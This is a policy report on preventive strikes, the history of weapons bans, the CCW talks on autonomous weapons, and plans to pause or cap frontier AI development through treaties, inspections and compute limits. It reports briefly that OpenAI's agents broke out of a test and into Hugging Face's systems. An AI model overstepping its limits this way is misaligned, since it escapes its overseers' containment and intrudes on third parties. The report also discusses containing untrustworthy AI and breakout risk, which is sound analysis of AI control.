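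| Attack | Target | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | Osirak reactor, before it started up | Several years on the plutonium route | A secret programme to enrich uranium |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | Reactor at al-Kibar | Apparently permanent | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Stuxnet computer worm on Iran, around 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz | From almost nothing to two years | Iran replaced the machines and expanded |
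| Sabotage in Iran, April 2021 | Power supply at Natanz | About nine months at that plant, by officials' early estimate | Iran began enriching uranium to 60% within days |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and other sites | From a few months to two years | Inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium, and war returned in 2026 |

Supporters of preventive strikes usually cite Israel's attack on Osirak. The bombers destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never got a bomb. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced the Iraqis onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite great inefficiency, they were close to building a bomb ten years later. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it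 ended the programme.

The raid set Saddam Hussein's scientists back by years, but part of that delay was lost because he became more determined and they learned to hide their work. A government hit by a MAIM attack would likewise scatter its next project and make it harder to see, which would remove the visibility that MAIM depends on.

The attackers tried several steps of escalation in turn against Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, made centrifuges spin until they broke while the control screens showed nothing wrong. Officials in the Obama administration thought it had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years, but outside analysts who looked at Iran's output of enriched uranium found little lasting effect. The 2021 sabotage did more visible damage, and Iran responded by enriching uranium closer to weapons grade than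 it ever had.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and commanders for twelve days, and American bombers joined in with their heaviest conventional bombs. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, but the Pentagon soon said it was closer to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, nobody outside Iran could say for certain where it was. The strikes did not settle the dispute, and the United States was at war with Iran again in 2026, less than eighteen months later. It is not yet clear how much further the 2026 campaign has set Iran back.

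A delay of a few months to two years would matter more in AI than it did in Iran. The American lead is about four to eight months, so sabotage that delayed the leader by a year would put it behind. That makes an attack more tempting to the country in second place and retaliation more likely, since the victim could restore its position by doing the same. The delay might also be shorter than one would expect from the damage. Unlike a centrifuge hall, a model can be copied, so engineers can store it in several places and start again on other chips.

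Every attack in the table was also on a country without nuclear weapons. Great powers have been much more careful with one another. American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but in September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they preferred a Chinese test to an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. Soviet officials considered a similar attack in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal, but did not carry it out. For MAIM to work, Beijing and Washington would each have to believe that the other would attack a nuclear power, even though neither superpower attacked China's nuclear sites.

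Syria is the only country in the table whose programme ended with a single attack. It had relied on North Korean help to build one reactor and had no nuclear industry of its own from which to start again, whereas the United States and China both have their own AI industries.

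## Banning a kind of weapon

A prohibition is an agreement that forbids a weapon or an activity altogether. When rivals prohibit a weapon, they give up that one but remain free to compete with all the others. Over more than a century, states have gone wrong at least once at each step a prohibition requires: defining the weapon, choosing a forum, deciding whether the rule will be legally binding and whether anyone will check compliance, and bringing in the states that matter.

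| Ban | Leading military powers | Inspectors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Joined by 1914, except the United States | No | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Use of gas and germs in war, 1925 | Joined, though Japan and the United States waited until the 1970s | No | Several states broke it, mostly against enemies who could not reply in kind |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Joined | No | The Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years |
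| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Joined | Yes | States destroyed everything they had declared, but Syria kept some back |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Joined | No | No confirmed use in war |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out | No | Most states gave them up, but five have left since 2025 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | The same four stayed out | No | Lithuania left in 2025 |

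### Defining the weapon

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread poisonous gas. No army had such a weapon yet. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, opposed the ban partly because he thought nobody could say whether an untried weapon was especially cruel.

In October 1914 German gunners fired shells that held shrapnel as well as an irritant chemical, so gas was not the shells' sole object. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. Germany could claim to have kept its word because a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain released chlorine five months later, and by the end of the war gas had killed roughly 90,000 people.

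Better drafting would probably not have stopped German generals who wanted to break a deadlock, but the loophole gave them an excuse. The conventions of 1972 and 1993 avoid it by defining biological and chemical weapons according to their purpose. Any germ or toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless somebody holds it for a peaceful use, in a type and quantity that fit that use. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to treat water, even though using it in a bomb is illegal. This approach is the best precedent for restricting a technology with civilian uses, though inspectors must work out what the owner intends.

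The 1995 laser ban was narrower. It forbade lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or as one of several, which closed the loophole that Germany had used. It allowed the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, although these can also blind people. The timing also helped, because no army depended on blinding lasers, although the United States had prototypes and a Chinese company was offering one for export.

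The 1997 mine treaty has the definition most relevant to autonomous weapons. It bans mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes near, but allows mines that a soldier sets off by command while watching the ground. More than 160 states have at some point accepted this distinction between a weapon that a human fires and one that its victim triggers.

### Choosing a forum

If a conference decides by consensus, every state has a veto. When the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discussed mines in the mid-1990s, they could agree only on modest limits, such as requiring mines to be detectable. Canada then invited every government that wanted a full ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 94 states signed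 that treaty in Oslo in 2008. Both treaties were strict and quickly negotiated because the states that disliked them did not take part, and those states have not joined since.

A majority vote in the UN General Assembly is a compromise between the two methods. It can create a treaty quickly, but it cannot make countries join. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China and Russia abstained. China joined in 2020, but Russia has never signed. The United States signed and later announced that it would not ratify.

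Consensus can produce a strong ban when the main rivals already want one. The chemical weapons talks in Geneva continued through the 1980s and succeeded only after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks.

### Choosing a legal form

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while a political declaration is only a public promise. The history of biological weapons suggests that this difference can matter less than diplomats expect. In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, though no treaty required it, and the country destroyed its stocks within a few years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme.

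A binding treaty can also forbid less than it appears to. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of gas and germs in war but let states make and store both. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made the ban a promise not to use these weapons first. Italy and Iraq broke it even though they had joined the protocol. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s.

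The case for a treaty is stronger in the long run. Nixon's successors could have reversed his decision with another announcement, but a parliament usually has to approve a treaty, and officials, soldiers and arms companies then plan around it.

### Deciding on verification

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as part of a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the programme but had little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted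 it only in 1992.

States later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of honest companies. Opponents of inspecting AI laboratories now make much the same argument.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that inspections can help a ban work. Governments declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia held almost 40,000 and the United States nearly 28,000. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction and visited chemical plants. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The process was expensive, but no other treaty has eliminated so much of a weapon that armies had stockpiled.

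The inspectors were much better at counting the weapons governments declared than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The British government found that Russian agents had used a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, less than six months after Russia declared its stocks destroyed. Under the convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site at short notice. Such inspections might have caught this cheating, but no government has ever demanded one.

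### Bringing in the states that matter

Supporters of the mine and cluster-munition treaties hoped that a ban would shame the states that didn't join, and this partly worked. Trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 a year in the late 1990s to about 3,500 in 2013. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, though the United States had never signed the treaty banning them.

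Shame restrained countries much less when they were fighting a major war. Russia used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine after its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine, which had joined the mine treaty but not the cluster-munition treaty, used American cluster munitions in response. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. All five border Russia and said they could not give up a weapon that Russia was using. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster-munition treaty.

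A ban's value to each member therefore depends on whether that member's likely enemies have joined. Russia's absence from a ban did not endanger Portugal, but Finland had a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia to defend.

### Why some bans held

The usual explanation is that states give up weapons they do not much need. An army that can shoot soldiers has little reason to blind them. Gas drifts with the wind, and it does less harm than high explosive to troops wearing masks. Germs work slowly and may infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons when Nixon gave up biological ones.

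More useful weapons have been harder to ban. The 1899 conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, for five years. By the time states considered renewing this ban in 1907, aircraft were beginning to look promising, and Germany, France and Russia did not sign. The violations of the gas ban fit this pattern, because gas was very effective against Ethiopian soldiers and Kurdish villagers, who had little protection.

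The Soviet germ programme is hard to explain if biological weapons were nearly useless, because Moscow spent two decades on it. The likely reason is that Soviet planners thought the weapons were useful, and some suspected that the Americans were cheating too. So a weapon's low value is only one government's opinion, and a rival may secretly disagree.

Germany never used the nerve agent tabun in battle during the Second World War, even when it was losing, probably in large part because it feared retaliation. German factories had made about 12,000 tonnes of this potentially decisive weapon, which the Allies did not know about. Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too, and Allied bombers could have dropped other gases on German cities.

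The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither usefulness nor fear fully explains why states have held back from using gas. He thought the failed ban of 1899 still mattered because it marked gas as a weapon that civilised states should not use, an idea that later governments inherited. He may well be right about gas, but the taboo took decades and a world war to form, and it never protected people whose enemies thought they could get away with using gas.

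### What a ban on autonomous weapons would cover

Autonomous weapons are much more useful than blinding lasers, since jamming does not stop them. In Ukraine many drones hand control to software for roughly the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are a partial substitute. Nobody can jam the cable, but it limits their range and can snag or break. Fear of retaliation does not deter either army, since both already use the technology.

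The effect of a ban therefore depends largely on how broadly it defines the weapon. The US Defense Department uses a broad definition, which covers any weapon that can pick its own targets once activated. In 2018 China proposed a very narrow one, limited to weapons that are lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what their makers expected. No military would want such a weapon, so China would give up nothing by agreeing to ban it.

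The CCW's expert group spent three years looking for wording that everybody could accept. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. A weapon still counted if a human had set the target's parameters. Under this wording, the Zaporizhzhia drone would probably have been an autonomous weapon, even though humans had chosen the petrol station.

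The group agreed on a different definition in September 2026. An autonomous weapon is now a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), thinks the change matters more than the group's chair admitted. The earlier wording, "functionally integrated", covered a component only if the weapon needed it to work. Under the new wording, nobody can list in advance which parts make up the autonomous weapon in a network where any of several sensors can pass a target to any of several weapons. A radar that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review because it could pass targets to one.

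The reference to loss of life, which was not in the December wording, may also cause trouble. Read literally, it could exclude a drone from the definition when it destroys unmanned equipment but include the same drone when it hits a vehicle with a driver.

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban systems whose effects nobody can adequately predict. In August the ICRC (2026) also recommended a ban on systems designed or used to target people directly, and a rule that the others may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other proposals would limit how long and over how large an area a weapon may search for targets.

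A rule that let software follow a target a human had picked, but not search a town for people to kill, would be better than banning autonomy outright. It would preserve most of last-mile autonomy's usefulness against jamming. Armies would still give up something valuable, since drones in Ukraine hunt individual soldiers every day.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be far harder to verify than the ban on chemical weapons. The same drone can attack a target chosen by its operator or select its own, and a software update can switch it from one to the other after inspectors leave. Investigators can examine wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, and a treaty could require armies to keep records of each attack. But a drone's computer may not survive the explosion, and the army that fired it would hold the records. In the Mother Jones article, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute adds that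 individuals and criminal groups can buy or build autonomous weapons. In practice a ban would depend mainly on armies restraining themselves, as the laser ban does, but they would be much more tempted to cheat.

### The American and Russian positions

Russia argues that new rules are unnecessary. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law applies to weapons that use AI, that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. The United States also relies on existing law and prefers voluntary guidelines.

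Existing law already forbids armies to attack civilians with any weapon, including autonomous ones. But it does not settle how much control a commander needs over a weapon that picks its target an hour after launch, or who is responsible if it picks the wrong one. Whether autonomy would spare civilians is also uncertain. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drones caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. That figure includes semi-autonomous drones but does not separate them from remotely piloted ones, so it does not show whether autonomy increases or reduces civilian casualties.

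China has been more accommodating. It welcomed the September report and was among the states that signalled in November that they could support or accept a new protocol, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Given the definition China proposed in 2018, its support for a protocol is little indication of which weapons it would give up.

### Voluntary rules

Governments that dislike a treaty have put more work into nonbinding promises. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Around sixty governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 states backed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present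 endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit. States that endorse it promise to test military AI properly, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed this when it revised the text in November 2023.

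These documents cover military AI that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss, such as software that recommends targets to a human. They also let armies compare methods of testing and training, which can prevent accidents even if no rival signs. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, thought states might be missing a chance to connect this work with the talks on autonomous weapons. As a restraint on an arms race, though, the voluntary approach has weakened. The summits lost the support of the two main competitors as the texts became more specific, and no state has had to cancel a weapon because of the declaration.

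### The September elements and the October vote

States in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their November 2023 meeting, Russia held up the rules of procedure for more than a day, and the states then told their expert group only to consider the "elements" of a possible instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023). The group met formally for thirty days over the next three years.

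It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Besides the definition, the elements include a statement that the laws of war apply, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with them, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility when things go wrong. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called this a "monumental result".

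Supporters of a treaty were less pleased. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Without rules on development, armies can build and buy weapons they may not lawfully use, much as they stockpiled gas under the Geneva Protocol.

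The chair removed another paragraph himself. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that some of them could not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph covered manufacturing, among other things.

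Opponents of a treaty still agreed to a report, possibly because they wanted enough progress to keep the subject inside the CCW, where they have a veto. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) described this motive just before the final session. Consistent with this, Russia's delegate praised the report in September and said that taking the issue to any other forum would be counterproductive.

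On 29 October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine states abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution did not require the instrument to be a treaty, which probably made it easier to support, and the General Assembly cannot give orders to the CCW. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, a majority that would have been enough in almost any other forum.

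### The November 2026 Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what the group should do next. They had two detailed proposals. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. A protocol is an addition to the CCW that binds the states which accept it. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days a year for two years, with a draft protocol in 2028.

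Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and most of the bargaining then took place behind closed doors. Magnus Løvold of the pro-treaty group Lex International followed it. He writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a protocol, but by Thursday evening the draft contained alternatives to every important phrase.

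The majority gave way step by step on the last night. It first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions in place of a "protocol", then gave up the presumption that the instrument would be a protocol. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed from the text.

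Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, and both had worked to weaken earlier drafts. But diplomats cited by Antena 3 said Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. This suggests that the United States might accept a weak agreement that Russia would still refuse.

### What the mandate to 2028 commits states to

Under the November decision, the parties have committed themselves to two things:

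- The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures.
- In 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. A binding protocol is one possibility.

They have not committed themselves to:

- negotiating a treaty, or completing an instrument of any kind if they cannot agree on one;
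- including any prohibition or restriction in it;
- pausing the development, sale or use of any weapon in the meantime.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to A News. It is, and the new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the group must now work on an instrument, not just its elements. But any party can block an agreement at several points. The group has to agree on a text and its legal form, and the CCW parties then have to adopt a protocol by consensus. After that, each state decides whether to be bound.

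Even if negotiations succeeded, a new protocol would take years to come into force. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and the two most recent new ones, on blinding lasers and on explosives left behind after wars, each took about three years from adoption. A protocol on autonomous weapons adopted at the end of 2028 would probably come into force around 2031. By then armies would have had years to build their tactics around the weapons, a problem the drafters of the laser ban avoided.

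States that want a ban sooner can negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for mines. Campaigners have already suggested the General Assembly, where neither Russia nor the United States has a veto. Such a treaty could bind many countries, set a standard for arms companies and make exports harder. The countries most likely to use the weapons would be the hardest to persuade. Ukraine was among the states that spoke in favour of a protocol in November, but for Ukraine, joining a treaty without Russia would mean giving up its autonomous drones while Russia was still attacking its cities with them.

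## Stopping or capping the most advanced AI development

A ban on autonomous weapons would still let companies and governments race to build more capable general systems. States could limit that race by prohibiting frontier AI development beyond a certain point, or by capping it, which would let development continue below an agreed numerical limit. Either remedy needs the consent of both the United States and China, and no government has tried either.

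### What to limit, and where to set the limit

Negotiators would first have to choose between forbidding a result and forbidding an input. A ban on superintelligence, the result most people want to prevent, is easy to explain but hard to enforce, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. By the time anyone can show that a system is superintelligent, the ban has already failed. Training compute is an input that engineers can measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs, and they can estimate the total before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability, so developers will look for ways to get more capability from the same amount.

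The next choice is how high to set the cap. A cap above the largest existing models requires companies to give up little, but it may be too high, since nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. A lower cap, below the size of those models, leaves a wider safety margin but takes away something companies already have.

Negotiators then have to decide who the limit covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A lasting limit therefore has to cover every country that could build frontier AI, including the private companies there.

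Finally, the agreement has to say when the limit may rise. Negotiators can set a date, but it may arrive before anyone knows how to control stronger systems. They can set a condition instead, but rivals may disagree about whether it has been met.

### MIRI's draft treaty

A paper by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the institute whose four trajectories appeared earlier, contains the full text of a treaty that bans superintelligence and limits AI training. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended.

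| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft would ban training above a low compute limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the limit, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the limit. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but restricts further training, which could make them much more capable.

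The rules on chips are meant to make the rules on training enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared building under constant monitoring. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an unregistered cluster of this size could run small experiments but would find a banned training run impractical. Owners would keep their chips and could continue selling access to existing models. Chip factories would also be monitored, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

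The draft gives governments 120 days to find and register all these clusters, although a timetable in an appendix gives them until the second year to register the smallest. It also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council on which each would have a veto. The head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. One condition for lifting the limits would be that researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

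They do not expect anyone to sign the whole text soon, so they sketch six stages:

1. The two governments make joint declarations, promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, disclose their most consequential systems to each other once a year, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
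4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, with safeguards.

The safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 belongs in the second stage. That is still far from the third stage, in which each side gives something up.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a long slowdown with a pause near the end. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the American government adopts the group's proposal, Plan A. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

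| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Congress passes a modest transparency law, and AI becomes the main issue in the presidential election |
| About 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, declare their chips and stop training new models |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in inspected data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts |
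| About 2040 | Superintelligence, once researchers are very certain that they can align it |

The main rule in the 2030s is openness. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that all new AI research and training would take place in data centres where inspectors from several countries log the work and publish it. Other data centres would serve customers in private, as they do now, but the connections between their chips would be too slow for efficient training. Publishing the research would help companies in other countries catch up. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want this because they fear that one government or company could otherwise use AI to dominate everyone else.

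Plan A pauses development at the level of top human experts, on the view that people could still keep such systems locked inside secure data centres even if the systems were untrustworthy. Vast numbers of them would then work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, describes the terms for restarting. Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence is built only after that, and if the AIs advise waiting until 2100, people should wait. Two rival governments could easily disagree about whether they were certain enough, and the side that felt it was losing would have reason to decide sooner that they were.

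Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons against going more slowly. Arms treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. The project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of AI chips, so a government could hide the other 1.5% and might use them to build something dangerous in a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university's computers could eventually train what now takes a huge data centre.

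A pause meant to last decades, which the project calls Plan S, would run into all three. But Plan A allows companies to build far more data centres, all of which could be used in a new race if the deal failed. Kokotajlo guesses that a hundred times more compute would make AI research about ten times faster. He proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. In the story, China puts its new ones in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, so that each side could quickly seize or wreck the other's.

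Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that enforcement through inspections and missile strikes may be too slow. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the cheating side might already have finished the dangerous part of its work, or copied its best model elsewhere before the missiles arrived. This is a serious weakness in a plan meant to prevent a sudden dash. MIRI's draft has a milder version of the problem. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, though a dangerous system would probably need much more computation. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more, but they rejected this option because it would sacrifice too much useful AI.

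The choice between the two designs depends mostly on how long a deal between Washington and Beijing would last. MIRI's long halt is safer if the deal could hold for thirty years, but if it would collapse in ten, Plan A at least uses the time. The AI Futures Project is itself unsure and says Plan S might be better. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regrets a story in which little happens until China agrees, because he now thinks strict American rules would make a deal more likely.

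### Who has asked for restraint, and what governments answered

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI laboratory that year.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until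 it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The statement specifies what to prohibit and when the prohibition could end, but not the level at which development should stop or how to stop it. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one way to fill this gap.

The next appeal came from employees of the leading laboratories, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It had 1,324 signatures by Willison's count, and Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason for seeking an international effort, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country is under intense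 pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter, according to Kokotajlo, who had expected them to keep racing. OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These responses were easy to give, because they don't commit the companies to anything until a government acts.

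The American government has refused to pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That objection addresses the United States stopping alone, but the employees had asked for an international effort so that nobody would have to stop alone.

Beijing has not offered to pause either, although Xi has called for cooperation on AI. Chinese companies are still developing advanced AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. Neither government appears to have tested the other's refusal with a formal offer.

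### Could self-interest lead to a pause?

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium need not depend on goodwill. In their model, two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause, with none. Pausing slows a state down. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be much greater than 1.

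A simplified version shows how the argument works. Suppose that the two states are equally capable and *W* is 1. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of eventually winning. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time, a number invented for this example. Catastrophe can follow only if the winner raced. State A's expected payoffs are then:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
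| **A races** | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too when *C* is above 1.5. If B races, *C* must be above 7.5 for A to do better by pausing. So both race when *C* is below 1.5, and both pause when it is above 7.5, whatever the other does. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in the stag hunt.

Roussel and colleagues find these three situations in their full model, and a fourth when one state is ahead. In the fourth, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the state behind sees a chance to win and races. American officials who oppose a pause are in effect predicting this outcome. Based on the model, it may be less likely if the winner shares the benefits. If the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3 as a result, the lower threshold in the example falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

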